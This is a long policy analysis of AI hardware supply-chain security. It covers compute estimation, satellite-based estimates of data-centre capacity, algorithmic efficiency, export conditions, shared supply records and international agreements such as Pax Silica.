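Sabotage calls for protection and quick repair. A saboteur can choose the part that takes longest to replace, such as a large transformer, and can strike the warehouse as well as the factory. Spreading stocks and spare parts over several sites therefore helps more than building one large reserve. Intelligence agencies can warn a plant's owner of a planned attack, which a market analyst could not predict from prices. The attacks on Ras Laffan were sabotage in this sense, but they also caused a shortage for buyers thousands of kilometres away, so they required remedies for both.

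Tampering is the hardest supply problem to notice because the hardware arrives on time and appears to work. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in them and sold them to the armed group Hezbollah. A tampered AI server could leak model weights or give outsiders access. A large stockpile gives no protection against tampering, since it may be full of altered parts. Buyers need records of who handled each component, checks on its built-in software, and physical inspections.

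Inspecting a sample works well only against widespread tampering. If 1% of 10,000 servers contained an altered part, checking 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time, provided the inspectors could recognise the part. If a spy had altered a single server, the same inspection would have a 3% chance of finding it, so the company would have to concentrate its checks on the machines that hold the model weights.

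## Why information about AI progress and control of its supply chain go together

A government that inspects AI servers for tampering also learns how many there are and who runs them, which is evidence about AI progress. Sharing information and managing the supply chain overlap in three other ways. A state that sells AI hardware can ask the buyer for information in return. Several governments and companies each hold part of the records that would reveal a weak point in the chain. An unexplained shortage or build-up can look like a hostile act.

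### Estimating training compute

Hardware is evidence of capability because a developer needs a great deal of computation to train a frontier model. An outsider can estimate the amount with a formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, reports in *Estimation* that utilisation is typically 30–50% in large training runs.

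Suppose a company has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 using 16-bit numbers. It trains a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

This is about 30 times the EU's notification threshold and three-fifths of what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of. But outsiders rarely know any of the inputs exactly.

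| Input changed | Range | Result (× 10^26 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.1 |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 2.3 to 3.9 |
| Time | 60 to 120 days | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| Number of chips | 71,000 to 140,000 | 2.2 to 4.4 |
| All three | | 1.1 to 7.3 |

The highest result is more than six times the lowest. The number format can change the result by another factor of two, because an H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Real estimates can be just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations, based on a remark that the training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

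Estimates this rough can distinguish a frontier project from a small one, but they can't show which of two close rivals is ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind 1.6 million, but DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. In the race models, news that a rival is close most affects how much care a competitor takes, but chip counts are least reliable for judging whether a rival is close.

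### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images and public records.

Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. An AI building therefore needs far more cooling. The buildings in Horinger's northern zone look almost the same as the others but have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye left them out. They estimated that four other buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment, based on the type, size and number of cooling units on them.

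Next they looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan is turning because the satellite records different colours a moment apart. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use.

To estimate the number of chips from the site's power, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the district. The resulting estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

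Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have had only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, so the ranking is much more certain than the chip count. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's figure to 5.5%.

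A 14-fold gap between two sites does not mean a 14-fold gap between the models trained there, because several developers can share a site. Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceX's AI division and Reflection all use Colossus 2. If Huawei trained a single model on all of Horinger under the conditions of the worked example, the formula would give about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, half as many as for Grok 4.

The method has known errors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside. In the United States, local permits provide a second check, and a permit for a Google site in Omaha almost exactly matched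 Epoch's cooling estimate. Many other places publish less. Epoch estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that can also use customs declarations, chip orders and electricity records should be able to do better.

### Better algorithms weaken the evidence

A chip count becomes less informative as algorithms and training data improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, found estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

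The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed and found an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly developers could match an existing capability with less compute. The table's last column shows how many chips a developer would need two years later to repeat the 100,000-chip run in the same time.

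| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 39,000 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 25,000 to 2,800 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1,000 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 28 |

The cost of running models has also fallen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 3.2-fold annual drop for open-weight models with a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, excluding the effect of better hardware.

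These figures suggest that a small chip count offers little assurance about existing capabilities. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that compute-based controls would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Chip counts are better evidence of who can build the most capable model. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that training compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The compute used to train the best models grew almost 5,000-fold over that period, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, and even within one company some models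 used compute 40 times as efficiently as others.

Many efficiency gains may depend on having a lot of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as compute increases. A developer with few chips could copy both and benefit much less. However, the study extrapolates from experiments far smaller than real training runs.

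Mertens and colleagues' data also end just as developers were putting more effort into post-training, which their measure of compute leaves out. Later in 2025, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model, according to a study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to who can stay at the frontier for several years, but a poor guide to how good a particular model is.

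Governments can learn more by comparing chip counts with test results. Leading open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are only months behind closed models on cyber tasks, although China's largest data centres are far smaller than America's. A government with only the test results or only the chip count would not notice this mismatch. Chinese developers may be using their chips very efficiently, which would suggest that other countries with few chips could catch up too. They may be distilling American models, which would suggest that companies need to protect their models better. Or they may be renting chips that are missing from the count, which would suggest that cloud providers need to check their customers.

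### Inference and distributed training

Companies also use chips for inference, or running finished models for customers. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the company in the worked example used only a quarter of its chips for the final run, the total would fall to 7.8 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold. National totals are even less direct evidence, since the five leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

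A chip count still sets an upper limit on what a developer can train in a given time. It also helps estimate how many AI agents a state could run at once for hacking or research, which may matter as much as the size of its next model. But the number of agents also depends on efficiency. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Only the developer can say how it divides its chips between training and running agents, so a government that has counted the chips still needs to ask.

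Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that several frontier models had already been trained this way, so an observer has to count all of a company's data centres together. Someone trying to hide a training run could rent chips from several cloud providers and keep each part below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this is hard to detect unless the providers share information.

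Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, the largest models that companies have trained this way used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as Grok 4. For now, distributed training can conceal a small project much more easily than a frontier one. It also has innocent uses. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) suggests that it could help Europe combine its scattered data centres to train advanced models.

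### Conditions on hardware sales

A state has its best chance to track chips before they leave the country. Barnett argues that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, because so few factories make them. An export licence could require the buyer to report where it installs the chips and who uses them, protect model weights to an agreed standard, or give notice of a very large training run. Such reports would give the state information that satellite images do not.

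Trading chips for information can work well between allies, but supplying a rival also makes the rival stronger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The H200 is not Nvidia's latest chip, but IFP, a US think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of its generation. IFP also notes that developers have kept using older chips for frontier training for roughly four years. A buyer that broke its promises could therefore do without new deliveries for some time.

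Conditions may also push buyers towards other suppliers. Nvidia sold none of its H20 chips in China in one quarter of 2025, and a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

Foreign buyers would currently struggle to switch to Huawei. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had put off selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which expects the gap to narrow to 11-fold by 2028. Supplier states therefore have a few years in which buyers have little choice. If they use those years to impose heavy conditions, buyers will have more reason to fund alternatives, as South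 Korea did after Japan tightened its controls on chip chemicals in 2019. An honest buyer could easily report where its chips are, but a demand to inspect its customers' data would be a heavy condition.

### Why states need to pool their records

Huawei's 910C chip shows how little of a supply chain one government may see. Huawei designs the chip in China but has used silicon wafers from TSMC in Taiwan, memory from Samsung in South Korea, and production equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Huawei got around US restrictions by buying about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, Sophgo. Taiwan's records of those sales would have named Sophgo, not Huawei. The US government and private analysts found TSMC's silicon when they examined finished chips.

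Pooled records could reveal such a problem earlier. Suppose Taiwan's records show that a group of companies bought enough silicon for one million AI processors, while South Korea's show that the group bought enough high-bandwidth memory for only 600,000. Neither purchase looks strange alone, but together they mean that the group either has 400,000 processors it can't finish or gets memory from a source neither government knows about. In the first case, memory would be the weak point in the group's supply. In the second, there might be smuggling.

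Some of the missing records belong to cloud companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s. Even the low figure is about eight times the capacity of Horinger. The range is so wide because cloud providers are not known to have given their figures to the public or the US government. Billing records in the United States might provide these figures, which satellite images of Inner Mongolia cannot. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a "know your customer" scheme, under which providers would have to establish who is using their chips.

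Private researchers can do part of this work without governments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a public database that uses customs and production data to estimate which countries have AI chips. But such data rarely show how many weeks of stock a factory has left.

Companies and states have good reason to hide that information if they expect others to use supply as leverage. A record showing that a chipmaker has two weeks of packaging film left also shows how soon a cut-off would hurt it. Governments already bargain over supplies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports Howard Lutnick's statement that the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of essential materials. Allies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 may wonder how Washington would use a list of their weak points.

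States can reduce this risk by sharing less detail. A chipmaker could report only whether its stocks would last longer than an agreed number of weeks, and a small joint staff could hold the exact figures. Members could also promise not to use the data in trade disputes, much as members of the Frontier Model Forum may use each other's reports only for safety and security. No court would enforce such a promise between governments, so it is most credible when each member depends on the others' goods and data. Threats may win a single concession that is easy to check, such as a resumed shipment, but they are less likely to produce honest reports month after month, because a partner can leave things out without anyone noticing.

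### Explaining shortages and build-ups

Huawei had an innocent reason for not selling chips abroad, but a foreign government waiting for them might have seen the decision as political pressure. Horinger's fourth AI building was similarly ambiguous because it looked finished in the summer of 2026 but showed no sign of operating. Huawei might have been short of chips, still installing them, or keeping the building in reserve. A routine local government notice showed that the building had completed its acceptance paperwork around 23 September, which made it most likely that Huawei was still installing chips. Epoch now expects the building to open in late December.

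Chip build-ups are harder to interpret. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand, and might refuse to let others track the chips in their military data centres. A state preparing for a blockade of Taiwan would stockpile the same chips. A rival that assumes the chips are meant for getting around a ban may start stockpiling too.

A statement of good intentions is weak evidence, because a hostile state would make the same one. Evidence that is hard to fake is more convincing. A supplier can show that it has cut deliveries to domestic customers by the same proportion as deliveries abroad. A state building a reserve can announce the planned size and purchase dates in advance, which does little harm to a state with innocent aims but deprives a hostile one of surprise. Rivals would still need some way to check each other's claims.

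Even a true explanation can make matters worse. If a state admits that a new data centre is for training a frontier model, it may confirm that the race is close. Governments therefore gain more from explaining shortages, delays and emergency reserves than from explaining new training projects.

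## Agreements to watch and secure the supply chain

A government that wants to warn its allies about a shortage needs information that only companies have, and needs it before the shortage begins. At a minimum, it must collect data on each important company's stocks, orders, and capacity, and the names of any suppliers the company could not replace.

Stocks show how long a company can keep working if deliveries stop. Capacity shows how much more it could make for others, and a factory already running at 95% can't add much. Orders show demand, though they exaggerate it when chips are scarce. A carmaker that needs 100,000 chips may order that many from each of three distributors and cancel two of the orders when the first delivery arrives. Until then, the chipmaker sees demand for 300,000. An official can spot this only by comparing the buyer's figures with the seller's. Irreplaceable suppliers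 are often the hardest to identify, because a cloud company knows who sells it servers but may never have heard of Ajinomoto, whose insulating film is inside the servers' processors.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information to themselves. A customer who learns that a chipmaker's warehouse is full will ask for a discount, and a competitor who sees the chipmaker's customer list will know whom to approach. Foreign companies also worry about sending their order books to a government that owns part of a rival. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, which competes with Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung for manufacturing contracts.

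### The American data request of 2021

The US Commerce Department tried to collect such figures in September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. It published a questionnaire for chipmakers and their customers and gave them until 8 November to answer. It asked producers about their stocks, backlogs, delivery times and the three largest customers for each main product. Answering was voluntary, but the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she would use compulsory powers if companies did not cooperate.

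The request caused an outcry in Taiwan and South Korea, where politicians and companies feared it would expose trade secrets. TSMC replied but left out information about individual customers. In January 2022 the department reported that it had received more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chipmaker. The median chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. Demand was about 17% higher than in 2019, and factories were running at more than 90% of capacity. The worst shortages were in older, simpler chips, such as those that control cars and medical devices.

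These answers helped officials see that the main problem was a lack of factory capacity, which releasing stocks or speeding up shipping would not fix. But the survey took four months, and a typical buyer could last less than a week without deliveries. A survey like this can explain a shortage that has already started but is too slow to warn of the next one. The threat also had limits. TSMC gave the department the totals it needed for a report but not customers' names, so the department could not match orders to buyers and remove the double-counting.

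### Warnings between governments

Four later arrangements let governments warn or consult each other about chip supplies. They differ most in what officials can do after an alert.

| Arrangement | What starts an alert | What follows | Early use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US early warning mechanism, December 2022 | Either side sees signs of a serious disruption | Officials exchange information and consult | Monitoring of gallium and germanium after China's controls of 2023 |
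| EU Chips Act, in force September 2023 | The European Commission or a member state detects a serious risk | A special meeting of national experts; governments can then declare a crisis | No declaration over Nexperia in 2025 |
| Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement, in force February 2024 | A member asks for help with an actual or expected disruption | An emergency meeting within 15 days; help is voluntary | A tabletop exercise in September 2024 |
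| OECD semiconductor exchange network, 2023 | No formal trigger | Officials compare data and policies | Shared definitions and studies |

The EU–US mechanism came with a second agreement, under which each side tells the other about its chip subsidies so that they do not bid against each other for the same factory. In April 2024 they extended both agreements for three years and said that the early warning mechanism had been useful for monitoring the gallium and germanium markets. China had publicly announced its export controls on both metals, so the mechanism was helping officials track a known problem, which is easier than discovering a hidden one. The extension runs until 2027, but the Trade and Technology Council, the ministerial forum that created the mechanism, did not meet in 2025, so officials had a channel for sharing information but no regular meetings of ministers to act on it.

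The Indo-Pacific agreement has 14 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and India. Its Crisis Response Network can help a member find new suppliers or move goods faster. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is a member, so the home governments of TSMC and ASML would not be at an emergency meeting. The fifteen-day wait for a meeting may also be too long, because a company with a two-week supply of packaging film would have to stop making AI processors before the members met.

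Only the EU Chips Act gives governments power over companies. In ordinary times, companies mostly give the Commission information voluntarily. Once the member states declare a crisis, the Commission can demand information, require certain subsidised factories to fill urgent orders first, and buy chips on behalf of several countries. These powers would have done little for carmakers during the Nexperia dispute, because the chips they lacked were in packaging plants in China, where European orders had no force. The Commission has since proposed a Chips Act 2.0 to make supplies more resilient (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

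The network at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does the slower work of agreeing on shared definitions. Governments need these before they can combine their figures, because one may count a factory's output in wafers and another in finished chips.

An early warning system is more useful for hidden problems, such as a sole supplier close to bankruptcy, than for large public shocks such as Qatar's halt to helium production in March 2026, which was widely known within hours. But companies are least willing to report the hidden problems.

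### What the members of Pax Silica have signed

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, covers much more of the supply chain. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the US technology think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories to its declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some accounts count more because they include governments that attended the launch without signing. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026, in a week when ten countries joined, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). There were 25 signatories by August, and Paraguay became the 26th in October.

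The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes Pax Silica's membership as based on what each country can contribute: Japan and South Korea make chips and their materials, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest. Earlier American schemes dealt with minerals, chips and networks separately, so a country could be a favoured partner in one and a second-class partner in another. India, Singapore and the Emirates had objected to being placed in the second tier of a US rule on AI chips that the Trump administration dropped in 2025.

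The Netherlands was at first a partner rather than a member, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member, together with Germany, Sweden and Kazakhstan. Taiwan takes part without having signed. Canada is missing, although it belongs to the Five Eyes and has large mineral reserves.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and general. Its signatories encourage partnerships in eight areas, including energy, mineral refining, chips, transport and frontier AI models. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect investors from dumping and overcapacity, and screen investments for security risks. They also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. The December text printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a paragraph recalling President Trump's call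 for new economic alliances, but a copy on a Lithuanian government website omits that paragraph.

The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which includes AI models. Six months later, the US restriction on Anthropic's models cut off British and Japanese users, whose governments had both signed. They could not appeal to this commitment, because a government can endeavour to provide access and still decide against it.

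The declaration creates no joint reserve, secretariat or budget, and it does not require signatories to report their stocks or warn each other of shortages. The "trusted information networks" they hope to build are cables and data centres, not channels for exchanging warnings.

In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which is mainly about economic policy. The signatories support regulation that encourages innovation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and hope to attract private investment in data centres and in both open and closed models. They will also "explore opportunities" to export AI technology together. A country can sign this statement without joining Pax Silica, so signing it doesn't mean a government has agreed to work on supply security.

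### Projects and money

By late 2026 the United States had announced several projects under Pax Silica, but there was little evidence of spending.

| Project | Announcement | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million in US foreign assistance, plus private and sovereign-wealth money | No confirmed appropriation or payment |
| Pax Pass, Panama | Up to $50 million for an AI system that checks cargo | Applications closed in August; no confirmed recipient by 17 November |
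| Economic security zone, Philippines | A site of 16.2 square kilometres, with $70 billion of investment expected over ten years | No final agreements with companies by the summer |
| Foundry School | A manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University | Launched by June |
| Cooperation with Paraguay | Minerals and hydropower for AI infrastructure | No named projects, investors or schedule |

The details of the fund and the Panama project come from *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a small US outlet that checked the official records. In March, the State Department announced that it intended to work with Congress to allocate the $250 million. Until Congress provides the money and an agency signs a contract, no refinery or factory can count on it. Even the full amount would be small compared with the industry it is meant to support, since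 TSMC earns that much in about 14 hours.

Money from investment funds may turn out to matter more. The Atlantic Council reports that at least three Pax Silica members have made commitments through their state investment funds. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean names Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirates' Mubadala as potential investors, and wants to see "a few early wins". Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible results after the June summit and no clear public–private partnerships behind the projects.

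The Panama project is the closest thing to joint monitoring. Its software would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, flag suspicious shipments, and speed approved companies through customs. The State Department advertised the project on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. The public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0, which may be a clerical matter but leaves the actual funding unclear. If the system works, the department may extend it to other countries, including some outside Pax Silica, such as Indonesia. The system would track goods moving between ports, but not how much memory a chipmaker has left. Companies wrongly flagged as risky would need a way to correct the error.

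The Philippine zone is the largest project and the most disputed. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* reports that senators in Manila heard forecasts of about 200,000 direct jobs at a hearing in August. It also argues that new factories would give the United States and its allies a stronger reason to defend the surrounding sea routes, and would draw them further into the Philippines' maritime dispute with China. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos had joined protests by November. The forecasts of jobs and investment depend on companies that had not yet committed themselves.

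Paraguay's entry followed the same pattern. IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026) notes that the announcement included no investment commitments, construction schedule or financing. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, had told IANS in June that he wanted "tangible projects" (IANS's *AI security* (2026)). A US Senate committee has since called for a State Department strategy on Pax Silica, but its request is not yet law.

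### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's announcement, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. This is probably the accord that EconoTimes earlier reported as having nine members.

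The signatories agreed on a common way to decide what needs protection. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing methods that would give a hostile state a military advantage or undue economic power if it stole or bought them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, transport, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate deliveries. It also covers data, because the signatories recognise that a leak from these systems could harm them as much as a breakdown. Any serious scheme for pooling companies' stock figures would have to address the risk of leaks.

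The ten governments also propose five working groups on innovation-friendly policy, the use of advanced AI in industry, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for goods, and the security and resilience of AI technology. The supply chain group could take on joint monitoring. It is still undecided whether the group will collect figures from companies, and under what rules.

*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, notes that the declaration has not yet produced a common list of controlled technologies or a binding system of export limits. It cites a *Financial Times* report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign that week. Some EU members worried that Washington's proposed rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. On 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still put the number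 of signatories at ten. Without the Netherlands, the working groups would lack the government that oversees ASML.

Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed the new text in November. This may help them share information, since ten governments can agree on rules for confidential data more easily than 26.

### Pressure to choose between Washington and Beijing

Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft as saying that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Members would get access to shared AI investments but would lose their place if they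 also joined China's organisation.

The Chinese initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping launched it a year later. China has presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI more widely, especially with developing countries. In August, only Kazakhstan belonged to both groups.

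The Pax Silica Declaration does not forbid signatories from joining other organisations, so the draft letter would add a condition that members did not accept when they signed. If the working groups begin to exchange companies' confidential figures, the condition will be easier to justify, because members will have good reason to ask whether a participant also shares data with Beijing. That worry hardly applies to buying minerals. Kazakhstan is useful to Pax Silica because it could supply minerals that now come mostly from China, and if Washington forced it to choose, the coalition could lose the kind of supplier it was set up to find.

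China objects that the enterprise is exclusive. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson described AI as the common wealth of humanity and spoke against closed circles and ideological dividing lines. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' companies of customers. It is right about costs, since refining rare earths in a new Australian or American plant will cost more than buying them from China, at least for years. But it omits that governments are willing to pay more because China's export controls stopped car production in 2025.

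### Stocks, factories, joint purchasing and mutual aid

None of the agreements so far commits members to a particular remedy. Members could build stockpiles, pay for new factories, buy supplies jointly or promise to help each other in a crisis. These options differ greatly in cost and speed.

Stockpiling suits cheap materials that keep well. American manufacturers directly use roughly 20 tonnes of gallium a year, so at an assumed price of $2,000 a kilogram, a full year's reserve would cost $40 million. AI processors are expensive and lose value quickly. A reserve equal to six months of TSMC's sales would be worth about $80 billion, and if the chips lost all their value over four years, it would lose $20 billion a year. A country that owned such chips would do better to use them in a data centre than to store them.

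Filling a reserve also takes time when supply is tight. If producers can make only 5% more than their customers need, a reserve equal to six months' use takes ten years to build. Buying faster takes supply from other customers and raises the price. The leading chip processes have no surplus. Governments could therefore start with gallium, germanium and a few rare earths, and use other tools for memory and processors. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, suggests that members might hold shared reserves and insure each other's supplies.

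Building new factories addresses the cause of the problem but costs much more. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030, with more than €43 billion of public money. Germany offered Intel over €10 billion for a plant that Intel later cancelled. In 2025 the EU's Court of Auditors cited a Commission forecast that the share would reach only 11.7% by 2030. The Elcano Royal Institute blames much of the disappointing result on competition between European governments, each of which wanted the factory on its own territory. Joint investment would avoid this competition only if some members agreed to pay for plants in other countries.

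Refineries for rare earths cost less than chip factories, but they may need a price guarantee. MP Materials has one that sets a floor of $110 a kilogram for the main magnet metals. If the market price fell to $70, taxpayers would pay the $40 difference. On 5,000 tonnes a year, that would be $200 million, or $20 million each if ten governments shared it. Sharing would also give the refinery customers in ten countries. Even so, the Elcano Royal Institute expects some dependence on Chinese chemicals, equipment and know-how to last for at least a decade.

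The Atlantic Council also says that Australia and India cannot supply all the minerals that members need, so it proposes a fund for refineries in the countries that mine these minerals, many of which are outside Pax Silica. It adds that new plants need engineers and technicians, who are already scarce, and that members do not yet make it easy for these workers to move between member countries.

Joint purchasing can start within weeks because it needs no construction. Governments that place a joint order stop bidding against each other, and a small country gets the same terms as a large one. But a joint order does not increase the supply of chips. A supplier with a full order book has no reason to offer a discount, and customers outside the group wait longer. Joint purchasing does more good when several governments promise to buy from a plant before it is built, because the owner can use the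 promise to seek a bank loan.

A group of oil-importing countries set a precedent for mutual aid by founding the International Energy Agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and they have released oil together several times, including twice in 2022. They report their stocks routinely, which avoids much of the suspicion that a sudden request for data would raise.

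Chips are harder to share than oil because they are less interchangeable. A refinery can usually process crude from several countries, but a maker of AI processors spends months approving a new memory chip. Members of Pax Silica might find it easier to lend each other computing time than to share chips. If a shortage delayed a Manila hospital's new servers, the hospital could run its software in a Japanese data centre the next day, provided the two governments had already agreed who would pay and what would happen to the patients' data.

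### Whether mutual dependence restrains anyone

Bean lists the usual criticisms of Pax Silica: it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits. The Elcano Royal Institute goes further, calling the original declaration a political message that created no new policies. It sees the declaration as dividing the world into allies, who help build the technology, and clients, who may buy it on terms set by the United States. Allies would get supplies first in a crisis, but the United States would still judge who counted as an ally, and it prefers to deal with European countries one at a time. The institute wrote this before the EU signed, though the November signing, which included no EU member, fits its description.

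Helberg has made the opposite case, saying in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that America's opponents were turning supply chains into tools of coercion and that dependency was "being used as a leash". In the same speech, he said he wanted American-led systems to become "the global default". Under that policy, an ally that replaced Chinese minerals with American models and chips would depend less on Beijing but more on Washington.

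Defenders of Pax Silica can answer that the United States depends on its partners too. The Elcano Royal Institute itself counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has over 65% of the world market, and many of those regions are outside the United States. If Washington mistreated South Korea, it would risk its supply of the memory used in almost every Nvidia processor. On this view, a binding treaty matters less than the damage each side could do to the other. The lack of obligations also helped the group grow from seven signatories to 26 in under a year. A treaty that parliaments had to ratify could hardly have grown that fast.

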